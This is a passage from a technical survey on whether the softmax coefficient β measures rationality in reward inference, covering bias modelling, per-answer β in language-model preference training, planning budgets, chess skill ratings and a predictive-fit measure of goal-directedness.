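Their positive result considers the average over the data that a person would actually produce. It requires the probability of each choice to be strongly log-concave in the reward weights, which means that the log-probability curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then

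average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

where the divergence is an average over the states that the person visits, calculated at the true reward. With unlimited data, the reason is short. The observer picks the weights that fit best. Because the log-probability curves downwards, the true weights must fit worse than these by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. But the true weights cannot fit worse than the best weights by more than the model's divergence from the person. Combining the two gives the bound.

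The condition rules out cases where an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation example in which moving up is best when the weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The bound also depends on β, through c. Suppose a person chooses between two roads and the unknown weight is the utility gap between them. The curvature is then β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the better road. If the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, the smallest curvature, c, is about 0.2 at β = 1 and 0.0025 at β = 0.1. The factor 2/c rises from about 10 to about 800, so the same small error in the model could cause a much larger error in the inferred weight when the person is noisy.

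For particular biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of the bias. If the observer assumes a discount factor of γ₁ and the person uses γ₂, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

The bound shows that the divergence goes to zero as the bias does, but it is too loose to give useful numbers. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, the bound is 1,200. The divergence between a person who always takes one action and a model that picks among the five at random is only 1.6.

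In practice the errors were much smaller. Hong and colleagues simulated people in grid worlds who underestimated how often they would slip or were short-sighted, and found that small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad and the observer has to infer the pad's location.

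Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the imitated human policy, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. This is encouraging, but they created the intermediate models by mixing in the imitated policy, which was already the right answer. A model that a psychologist improves step by step might not approach the truth so directly. The reward also had only one unknown number, and they point out that a new environment could magnify a small error in the reward.

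### Modelling the bias

If a more accurate model of a person leads to a more accurate inferred reward, an observer could include the person's biases in the model. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, creating each bias by changing one part of the standard calculation of action values. They measured the observer's performance by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward, so lower is better.

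Biased people could reveal more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones. In small random environments, every type of bias except one based on prospect theory had some setting at which an observer who knew the bias learned more than from optimal behaviour. Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, where knowing nothing gives a log loss of 1.39. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the log loss was 1.38, because the driver merged between two other cars under all four rewards. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it fell to 0.69, because a driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while one who cared less merged.

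Softmax noise can be informative in the same way. A perfect maximiser takes the main road every day, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 3. A commuter with a β of 1 takes it 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer can infer from the frequency how much better the road is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases an observer learns nothing about the reward from perfectly rational behaviour but can identify it completely from softmax behaviour. The observer has to know β, though, because a higher frequency could equally well mean that the commuter chooses more carefully.

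When the observer wrongly assumed that biased people followed the softmax rule, the results were often worse than ignoring their behaviour. This can happen because log loss is high for confident mistakes. An observer who gives four rewards equal probability has a log loss of 1.39, but one who is convinced of the wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 1% has a log loss of 4.6. In one grid world, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because a larger one was beyond their planning horizon. An observer using the softmax model would infer that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more than the small one.

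Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 for the softmax model. Given what Ghosal and colleagues found about high values, some of the harm may have come from this high β rather than from the softmax rule itself. A lower β would at least have made the observer less confident.

In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still inferred rewards much better than one who assumed softmax. Even modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, for example by assuming a low discount factor for someone who planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

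If nobody knows which biases a person has, the observer could try to learn them from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Under the softmax rule, finishing late is a random error, so the observer cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse, because an observer who attributes the delay to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

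Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns a reward into a plan. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's plan matched the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means this cannot work without further assumptions, because any reward can be paired with a planner that would produce the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

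Learning the planner could give a better inferred reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so imprecisely that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, methods will need to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the loss of precision may now be smaller, but learning the planner still requires the extra assumptions.

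### A separate coefficient for each answer

Horter and colleagues apply these ideas to language models without modelling each bias in detail. For each comparison, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient for that comparison is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, for instance, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9. Horter and colleagues chose t and k by testing which values best separated correct answers from biased ones on a validation set.

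They used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated human preference labels. By default, three-quarters of the labels favored the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce answers with a high reward.

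The table gives the share of correct answers on CogBias. The language model scored 42.4% before this training.

| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, the share with three biased labels was 49.2% with the judge and about 10% without it, although the test had only 21 questions. The training hardly affected the model's score on TruthfulQA, a separate test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods.

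Horter and colleagues also tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and none did better than 1. If three out of four labels favour the biased answer, its reward must be higher by log(3)/β. Changing β changes the size of this gap but not its sign, so reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards the biased answer at all of these values. With equal numbers of labels for each answer, the gap is zero and the model performs at about chance level.

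Different values of β for different labels can change the sign. Let x be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. Suppose one label favours the correct answer and has coefficient β₁, and three favour the biased answer and have coefficient β₂. The log-probability of the labels is

log P(β₁x) + 3 log P(−β₂x)

where P(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Its slope at x = 0 is (β₁ − 3β₂)/2, and the function has a single peak, so the fitted reward favours the correct answer exactly when β₁ is more than three times β₂. The coefficients of 0.98 and 0.02 meet this condition easily. If we instead kept β at 1 and counted each label β₁ or β₂ times, the condition would be the same.

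The method depends heavily on the judge. On CogBias, Horter and colleagues first corrected the judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias, and it then picked the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the judge's knowledge of the right answers rather than from the simulated people's preferences, most of which were wrong.

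Horter and colleagues describe their method as downweighting comparisons, which is more accurate than calling β a rationality parameter, as they also do. In the softmax rule, β helps determine the probability of every option before the person chooses. In their method, β depends on which answer the person chose, so the same person facing the same question gets a β of 0.98 for the correct answer and 0.02 for the biased one. If the correct answer's reward is higher by 1, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of 73% and the biased answer 50%. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both describe how the person chooses.

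A low β also describes the simulated people poorly. It implies that they choose almost at random, but they picked the biased answer three times out of four. If the correct answer is better by 1, the β that fits their choices is about −1.1. An observer who knew that people fell for a certain question could use a negative β and treat their preference for one answer as evidence for the other. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that a known bias can be informative. Setting β close to zero discards that evidence. This is safer when the judge may be wrong, but it makes β a measure of how much the observer trusts an answer, which is close to how Ramachandran and Amir defined it in 2007.

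## Differences between agents that one coefficient cannot express

Horter and colleagues dealt with an oversimplified model by giving every answer its own β. Another approach keeps a single β and adds a parameter for something specific that β leaves out. The parameter is useful if it separates agents who would otherwise get the same β, or explains why equally careful agents get different ones. For example, a driver who always errs at the same three junctions can have the same β as one who errs at random, and a parameter for consistency would separate them. Agents also differ in which options they regard as the same, how far ahead they plan, what they know and when they take care.

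### Similar options

Suppose two commuters choose between a car and a red bus. One prefers the car by 1 unit of utility, and the other prefers the bus by the same amount. Both have a β of 1, so each takes their favourite 73% of the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Neither commuter cares about the colour, so both behave as before.

An analyst who now counts three options will mispredict both commuters. With a β of 1, the softmax rule predicts that the car lover will drive only 58% of the time and that the bus lover will take a bus 84% of the time. To match their actual behavior, the analyst must set β to 1.7 for the car lover and 0.3 for the bus lover. The paint on the buses therefore makes the car lover look more than five times as rational as the bus lover.

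Textbooks usually illustrate this with a car and a red bus that are equally good, so the agent chooses each half the time. Adding a blue bus that differs from the red one only in color should leave the car's share at 50%, but the softmax rule cuts it to a third at every β. This happens because the rule assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Pitis considers compelling for independent actions but not for similar ones.

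The problem is worse for routes, because most routes have countless near-duplicates. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are:

P(route) is proportional to exp(βR(route)) / Σ s(route, other)

R is the route's reward. The sum runs over all routes, including the route itself, and s measures how similar two routes are. If we scale s to be 1 for identical routes, it falls towards 0 as their features become more different. Two identical buses each have a sum of 2, so each gets half its usual weight and the car keeps its 50%.

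The extra parameter, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the buses differ slightly and their similarity is 0.6, the model gives the car a 44% probability. With a very small bandwidth, the buses count as separate options and the car's probability is 33%. A very large bandwidth also gives 33%, because even the car then counts as similar to the buses and all three weights shrink equally. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth from how the available routes are spread out, not from people's choices.

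In a test of the correction, people chose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw two more routes on the right, as short as the others. The softmax rule predicts that 23% of this group will go left, while the corrected model predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%. Only 37 people saw the extra routes, so the standard error is about 8 percentage points. The result is precise enough to reject the softmax prediction, but not to tell whether people grouped the right-hand routes completely or only partly.

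The correction also changes what an observer learns from a demonstration. Under the softmax rule, a route with many similar alternatives has a low probability even if it is excellent, so the observer learns too little from it, while a route with few similar alternatives has too much influence. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that observers inferred the reward better when they used the model that had generated the demonstrations, whether that was the softmax rule or the corrected version.

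Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The robot could consider only a sample of the possible movements, so its conclusions depended on the sample. In a task where the mug had to stay away from a laptop, the corrected model gave more consistent conclusions from a single demonstration when the samples were small. But when the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary softmax rule was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues think this is because a few unusual demonstrations dominated the softmax rule's conclusions every time. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment does not show which model was more accurate.

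### Planning depth

Suppose that at half of a city's junctions, the better of two turns is obvious at once, and at the other half, it pays off only five junctions later. A careful but short-sighted driver always gets the obvious junctions right and guesses at the others. A careless but far-sighted driver takes the wrong turn 25% of the time at every junction. Both drivers are right 75% of the time, so if the better turn is always worth 1 more than the other, both have a β of 1.1.

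The short-sighted driver would make no mistakes in a city where the benefit of every turn came immediately. If every benefit came late, that driver would be right only half the time, while the careless driver would still be right 75% of the time. The parameter that distinguishes them is the number of steps each driver looks ahead.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, show how to infer such a number from behaviour. They point out that under the softmax rule, the probability of an action depends on how good it is but not on how hard it is to find out how good it is. In their model, the agent runs a search for a limited number of steps and then acts on its estimates so far. The observer doesn't know this budget, so the model averages over the possibilities:

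P(a) = Σ p(b) × P(a given budget b)

Here p(b) is the probability that the agent has budget b. Calculating this sum takes little compute for many search methods. A 20-step search passes through every smaller number of steps, so a single run gives the predictions for all 20 budgets.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and then chose by softmax over their estimates, all with the same coefficient. The method recovered these planning depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model with a fitted β. The fitted β did not differ significantly between the agents. The test favours the new method because the agents followed exactly the process it assumes, but it shows that a fitted β can fail to distinguish agents with very different planning depths.

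The gains with real people were much smaller. In one experiment, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. A good speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more purple. The budget here is the number of steps speaker and listener take in reasoning about each other. With separate budgets for players of different skill, the model identified the right colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a model with separate values of β. With separate budgets for easy and hard rounds, it was slightly less accurate than the β model, at 82.7% compared with 83.5%.

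The budgets were still informative. The weakest players seemed to use words only literally, while stronger players sometimes allowed for how the listener would interpret them. The fitted values of β showed no such pattern.

Jacob and colleagues also predicted human chess moves. By fitting a budget to players grouped by rating, they reached an accuracy of 44.2%, compared with 43.8% for the best earlier approach. That approach uses a constant that controls how the search explores, not the softmax β, so the result provides little evidence about β. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, but also for players who faced stronger opponents or had more time, so a budget, like β, depends partly on the situation.

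### False beliefs

A perfect maximiser can look noisy to an observer who knows more. Suppose a commuter always takes the road that a traffic app shows as better, and the app is wrong on 27% of mornings. Another commuter always knows which road is better but carelessly takes the worse one 27% of the time. If the better road is always worth 1 more, both have a β of 1.

If the analyst sees what the app showed, the app user's choices turn out to have no noise at all, and their β is infinite. The extra parameter is q, the probability that the agent's information is right. If p is the softmax probability of taking the road that the agent believes is better, then

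P(better road) = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The app user has a q of 0.73 and an infinite β, while the careless commuter has a q of 1 and a β of 1. If the gap between the roads grows to 3, the careless commuter will take the better road 95% of the time, but the app user will still take it 73% of the time unless the app improves.

A commuter who misreads a map repeats the same errors, but the app's mistakes fall on different roads on different days, so checking for repeated errors would not reveal them.

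Several earlier papers improved reward inference by modelling a person's uncertainty or mistakes explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these papers all assume the person's policy stays fixed, which is unrealistic if the person is still learning.

### Learning

Suppose a newcomer to a city has a β of 3 and chooses between a main road and a side road. The main road is better by 1 unit of utility, but the newcomer at first thinks the roads are equally good and corrects this over five weeks. An analyst who estimates β using the true gap gets a different value each week because the newcomer's beliefs are changing, even though the newcomer's β stays at 3.

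| Week | Gap the newcomer believes in | Main road's share | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 90% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 95% | 3 |

Over all five weeks the newcomer takes the main road 77% of the time, which gives a β of 1.2. A long-time resident with a constant β of 1.2 would take it equally often over those weeks. But in the sixth week the newcomer will take the main road 95% of the time, while the resident will still take it 77%. To predict this difference, the analyst needs a parameter for how fast the newcomer learns.

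Abdel Sadek and colleagues model a learner with a fixed β that chooses by softmax over its current reward estimates, which approach the true values. They stress that the softmax rule is not a model of learning or exploration. It could represent exploration only if β grew without limit over time.

When the softmax learner faces the same decision every time, an observer can infer its rewards with a simple method. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each action and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Early mistakes matter less and less, because the learner's total error grows more slowly than its number of choices. But the observer needs to know β and the sum of the rewards, since adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the frequencies.

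For a wider class of learners, the observer can find out much less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider any learner whose average loss per decision, compared with the best policy, goes to zero. An observer can find the best action by assuming it is the learner's most recent one. But no method is guaranteed to find the sizes of the rewards, because the learner may end up always choosing the best action, which shows only which action is best.

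### Care that varies with the situation

One driver may concentrate at motorway exits and daydream in side streets, while another does the reverse. In this example, each has a β of 3 where they concentrate and 0.5 where they don't, and every correct turn is worth 1 more than the wrong one. On a trip with equal numbers of both kinds of turn, each driver is right 79% of the time, so both have an overall β of 1.3. On a trip with only motorway exits, the first driver is right 95% of the time and the second 62%.

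Lerner therefore replaces β with a function of the state, β(s). The probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ β(s)r(s)), where r(s) is the reward in state s and the sum is over the states the trajectory visits. This makes the ambiguity of scale worse, because the analyst faces it separately in every state.

Lerner acknowledges that the new parameters are redundant when the data come from one person, and proposes observing several people who share a reward but differ in where they take care. Sharing a reward doesn't remove the redundancy by itself, because doubling everyone's β at one junction and halving the reward there leaves every prediction the same. Lerner removes most of the remaining redundancy by making β and the reward weighted sums of a few features of the state. The only result so far is for simulated agents in a grid world, where the method recovered the parameters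 that produced their behaviour.

Lerner also describes an earlier method by Beliaev and colleagues, which estimates each demonstrator's expertise in each state and gives more weight to demonstrations from experts. Its policies outperformed those from the best existing imitation methods in grid worlds, robot tasks and chess endgames. The method uses its expertise estimates to learn a good policy, so it matters less whether they measure anyone's rationality.

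Strong chess players also play better in some situations than in others. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) examines players rated between 2,500 and 2,880, including the best in the world. They played worse when they were ahead than when the position was balanced, and worse when they were tired or the position was complex. More time tended to improve their play, especially early in the game. A single β for such a player averages over these conditions.

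### Two numbers for chess skill

Chess is a good setting for measuring decisions, because computer programs are strong enough to say how much worse each move is than the best one. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used this to build a model of human players with two numbers: s, for sensitivity, and c, for consistency. Let p₀ be the probability of the best move, p the probability of another move, and δ how much worse that move is. Then

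p = p₀^α, where α = exp((δ/s)^c)

The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which determines p₀. The difference δ is in units of a pawn, adjusted so that it counts for less when one side is far ahead. A smaller s makes the player more sensitive to every difference. A larger c makes the probability of a bad move fall more steeply as the move gets worse. If there are two moves and δ equals s, then α is about 2.7, and the player chooses the better move 67% of the time.

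A simpler version makes each move's probability proportional to exp(−(δ/s)^c). With c = 1, this is the softmax rule with β = 1/s. Regan and Haworth tried this version but found that the other worked better.

The table shows how two imaginary players, one with s = 0.05 and c = 0.4 and the other with s = 0.2 and c = 1, would do when choosing between two moves. It also gives the β that an analyst would fit at each difference.

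| δ | Sensitive player finds best move | Fitted β | Consistent player finds best move | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 14 | 54% | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 4.8 | 74% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 91% | 2.4 | 98% | 3.7 |

The sensitive player notices small differences better than the consistent player but makes more than three times as many large blunders. The consistent player is almost a softmax chooser, with nearly the same β at every difference. Real players are more like the sensitive one. Regan and Haworth's estimates of c ranged from about 0.43 to 0.54. With c = 0.5 and s = 0.1, close to their estimate for players rated 2400, the fitted β falls from about 10 at a difference of 0.05 to about 2.3 at a difference of 1.

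Regan and Haworth estimated s and c from tournament games between players with nearly equal Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, which depends only on game results. In games from 2006–2009, s roughly doubled from 0.078 among players rated 2700 to 0.165 among those rated 1600, while c fell only from 0.503 to 0.431. Most of the difference between strong and weak players is therefore in sensitivity, at least across such a wide range of ratings.

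Turning the two numbers into one rating takes a further step. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, explains that the trade-off between s and c is hard to assess directly. Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, instead calculate how much value a player with a given s and c would lose per move, on average, over a fixed set of positions from world championship games. They convert that loss into a rating with the formula

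rating = 3475 − 13,896 × average loss

The resulting ratings are accurate on average. They averaged 2739 across the world championship matches from 1972 to 2012, compared with 2741 for the players' official ratings.

But the rating depends on which positions are chosen. Suppose the two players in the table face only differences of 0.05 and 1. The sensitive player gets the higher rating if fewer than about 9% of the positions have a difference of 1. Above that percentage, the consistent player does.

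Even two numbers leave out some differences in skill. Regan and Biswas assume that making a move objectively better never makes players less likely to choose it. They doubt this assumption because weak players often prefer weak moves that look good at first sight, and they propose a third number for how deeply a player usually thinks.

Turk and Polson (2026) point out in *Chess Signatures of Play* that a player who is accurate only in simple positions can have the same average accuracy as one who is accurate only in complicated positions. The latter is suspicious, because the player may be consulting a computer when the position gets hard. The standard test for cheating compares how often a player chooses the computer's preferred move with how often the model predicts it, so the result doesn't depend on when in the game those moves occur. Turk and Polson instead test whether accuracy rises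 just after positions become difficult. In simulated games, their test caught 98% of blatant cheats but hardly any subtle ones.

### The case for a single parameter

Someone might know that people differ in all these ways and still choose a single β, because extra parameters need extra data and fit noise when data is scarce. Lindner and El-Assady, who want models of people to be personal, contextual and dynamic, concede that researchers use simple models mainly to keep learning tractable, and that realistic models will probably make learning harder.

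The evidence partly supports this reply. It favors models with few coefficients, but not always models with only one. Jacob and colleagues' budgets hardly improved predictions of what real people did. In games, too, Wright and Leyton-Brown's two-coefficient model predicted better than the five-coefficient one. But it still needed a coefficient for reasoning steps as well as β, and they conclude that limited reasoning and sensitivity to payoffs appear to be independent.

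A more serious objection is that the extra parameters may not be identifiable. Suppose the commuter's traffic app is wrong on only 10% of mornings, and the commuter chooses by softmax, with probability p of taking the road they believe is better. The probability of taking the road that is actually better is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which equals 0.8p + 0.1. A second commuter with the same β has perfect information but daydreams on 20% of mornings and picks a road at random. This commuter takes the better road with probability 0.8p + 0.2 × 0.5, which is also 0.8p + 0.1. The two commuters therefore take the better road equally often at every gap and every β. An analyst who sees only whether they took the better road could not tell false beliefs from daydreaming, however many trips they recorded.

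A record of what the app showed each morning would settle the question. Other parameters need other kinds of data. To measure how people group similar options, an experimenter has to add or remove options, as Bobu and colleagues did. To measure learning, the analyst has to record when each choice happened, and to measure planning depth, some choices must have consequences further ahead than others. Without such data, a single β is the better choice, but the analyst should treat it as a summary of the data, not as evidence that the agents differ only in noise.

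### When agents can only be partly ordered

One agent clearly ranks above another if it chooses at least as well in every situation that matters. This ordering is only partial, because two agents can each choose better in some situations, and then neither ranks above the other. Agents that follow the softmax rule with the same utilities and differ only in β can always be ranked, but adding a second parameter may leave some pairs unranked.

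In Regan and Haworth's estimates for 2006–2009, players rated 2300 had a better s than players rated 2200 but a slightly worse c. According to the formula, the 2200 group would be better only at differences of more than 7 on the adjusted scale, far larger than any in the data. The 2300 group is therefore more likely to find the best move in any real position, and we can rank it higher without deciding how to weigh s against c.

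Of the players rated 1800 and 1900, the 1800 group had the better s and the 1900 group the better c, so their curves cross, at a difference between moves of about 0.52, or two-thirds of a pawn in an even position. The 1800 group is slightly better at telling two moves apart when the difference is smaller than that, and the 1900 group is better at avoiding the mistake when it is larger. The estimates are also imprecise, since Regan's error ranges for the two groups' ratings overlap. An analyst can use these estimates to say which group does better on each kind of decision, but must also decide how often each kind comes up to rank the groups overall.

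The evidence may also cover too few situations to support more than a partial ordering. If the analyst had watched the short-sighted and careless drivers only at junctions where the better turn is obvious, the short-sighted driver would seem better. That result is correct for those junctions, but it doesn't determine which driver would do better where the benefits of a turn come later.

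## Measuring goal-directedness by predictive fit

The softmax rule can be useful even if β doesn't measure rationality, because an analyst can fit β and then report how well the fitted rule predicts the agent instead of β itself. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It bases the score on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. An agent is goal-directed towards a utility function, under this definition, to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it optimises that function.

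The assumption has to allow for imperfect agents, or a single mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that an agent could achieve, and for each one take the most random policy that achieves it. In an ordinary sequential problem, these are the soft softmax policies, one for each β from minus infinity to infinity. The analyst then

1. finds the β whose policy gives the agent's actual choices the highest average log-probability, and
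2. subtracts the average log-probability that uniformly random choice would give them.

The difference, added up over all the agent's decisions, is the score.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It sees where the cheese is and reaches it 80% of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1, so the gap is 2. The softmax rule predicts 80% when exp(2β) = 4, which gives β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then

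0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

If a mouse reaches the cheese in 16 of 20 trips, the fitted rule's average log probability per trip is −0.50. Random choice would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19 per trip. Over all 20 trips, the fitted rule makes this record about 47 times as probable as random choice does. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

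Doubling the utilities to 2 and −2 halves the best β to 0.35 and leaves the predicted 80% and the score unchanged. If the analyst instead fixed β at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the score of a mouse that always reached the cheese from 0.57 to 0.67.

### Properties and calculation

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, never changes the score. The score is zero if the agent chooses uniformly at random or if its choices cannot affect the utility. It is highest if the agent follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one, and it then equals the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision.

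Another theorem concerns intermediate goals. Suppose a driver's choices affect next week only through where the car is tomorrow. If the analyst can choose any utility function over each set of outcomes, the driver's score for tomorrow's location is at least as high as the score for next week's outcome. The analyst therefore doesn't have to wait until next week for evidence that the driver is pursuing a goal.

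To calculate the score, the analyst guesses a value of β, works backwards from the last decision to find the softmax policy, and compares that policy's average utility with the agent's. The analyst raises β if the agent does better and lowers it if the agent does worse. Repeating this always leads to the best β, because the quality of the prediction has a single peak. The mouse averages 0.6 per trip, as does a softmax mouse with β = ln 2, so the best β for the mouse is ln 2.

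For a known utility function and a fixed task, the score depends on the agent's behaviour only through its average utility. The average log-probability that the softmax rule assigns to an agent's run of choices equals β times its average return, minus a constant. The rule therefore predicts two agents with the same average return equally well, even if they make different mistakes.

An analyst who doesn't know the utility function searches over many functions as well as over β and reports the best score. MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network to represent the utility function. The search can miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound.

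### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach a goal in the top right. Cliff squares line the top row between them, and wind pushes the agent up an extra square 30% of the time. The agent gets a reward of 10 at the goal, −10 on a cliff square and −1 on any other square.

In one experiment, they made the task easier by adding goal squares and scored an optimal policy for each version.

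| Goal squares | Score with known utility | Score with fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-utility score falls as the task gets easier, although it rises slightly at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when more policies do well. All four policies are optimal and have an infinite β, yet one scores less than half as high as another. The fitted score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as it would if only those squares were rewarded. With one goal square, the fitted score is lower than the known one, probably because the search missed the best utility function.

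In another experiment, the agent moved at random with probability ε and otherwise took the best action. At ε = 0.1, the known-utility score was only 2.4, compared with 37.8 for an optimal agent, while the fitted score was 26.1. At ε = 0.5, the known-utility score was 0.2 and the fitted score was 2.9.

The softmax rule's assumption about errors probably explains the steep drop. This agent resembles the daydreaming commuter, whose mistakes are equally likely however much utility they lose. Suppose a driver takes the wrong turn 5% of the time at each of ten junctions. The wrong turn loses 0.1 units of utility at nine of them and 10 at the last. To allow for mistakes at the last junction, β has to fall to about 0.45, and the rule then predicts near-random choice at the other nine. The score is 0.64 out of a maximum of 6.9. An analyst who can fit the utilities will make all ten gaps equal, which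 raises the score to 4.9.

### The score as a scale

A scale of rationality must have comparable units, be recoverable from behaviour, be stable across tasks and rank agents by how well they choose. The predictive-fit score has comparable units because it consists entirely of log-probabilities. But it does not resolve the scale ambiguity, because a commuter can score higher than a neighbour either by being more careful or by having more at stake.

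The score also grows with the number of decisions. A driver who makes no mistakes at two junctions scores 1.4, while one who is right 80% of the time at ten junctions scores 1.9. Dividing by the maximum would correct for this, but not for the effect of an easier goal in CliffWorld.

The score is easier to recover from behaviour than β, because an optimal agent has a finite score but an infinite β. Small samples give scores that are slightly too high, although MacDermott and colleagues say that a record of the agent's choices gives an unbiased estimate. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a true score of zero, but it usually won't split ten trips evenly between moving toward the cheese and moving away from it. Fitting β makes this imbalance look like a preference, which raises the estimated score by about 0.05 on average. The method also requires the analyst to run other policies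 in the agent's environment, so a record of behaviour is not enough.

The score depends on which situations the agent meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places. With a gap of 1 everywhere, the driver who always takes the wrong turn at the same three of ten junctions scores 0.08 per junction on the usual route. If roadworks leave only those three junctions, the score rises to the maximum, 0.69 per junction, because the driver now gets every turn wrong.

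This happens because the score treats a perfect minimiser like a perfect maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the agent's performance is to be accidental, and that consistently terrible performance is also unlikely to be accidental. They also suggest a signed version, which is negative for agents that do worse than random. This version correctly ranks agents by average utility within one task, but average utility alone already gives that ranking.

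### Consistent mistakes

The table gives the scores of drivers with different numbers of fixed mistakes on the same ten-junction route, again with a gap of 1 at every junction. In the last column, the analyst can give every turn its own utility.

| Junctions always wrong | Score with known utility | Score with fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
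| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

A driver who errs at random 30% of the time scores 0.8 in both columns. With a known utility function, the score therefore can't distinguish this driver from one with three fixed mistakes. It also gives zero to a driver with five fixed mistakes, even though that driver is completely predictable.

The fitted score separates random mistakes from fixed ones, but only by treating the fixed ones as preferences. A large difference between the two scores shows that the agent departs systematically from the assumed utility function, but not whether the agent is mistaken or wants something else. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem.

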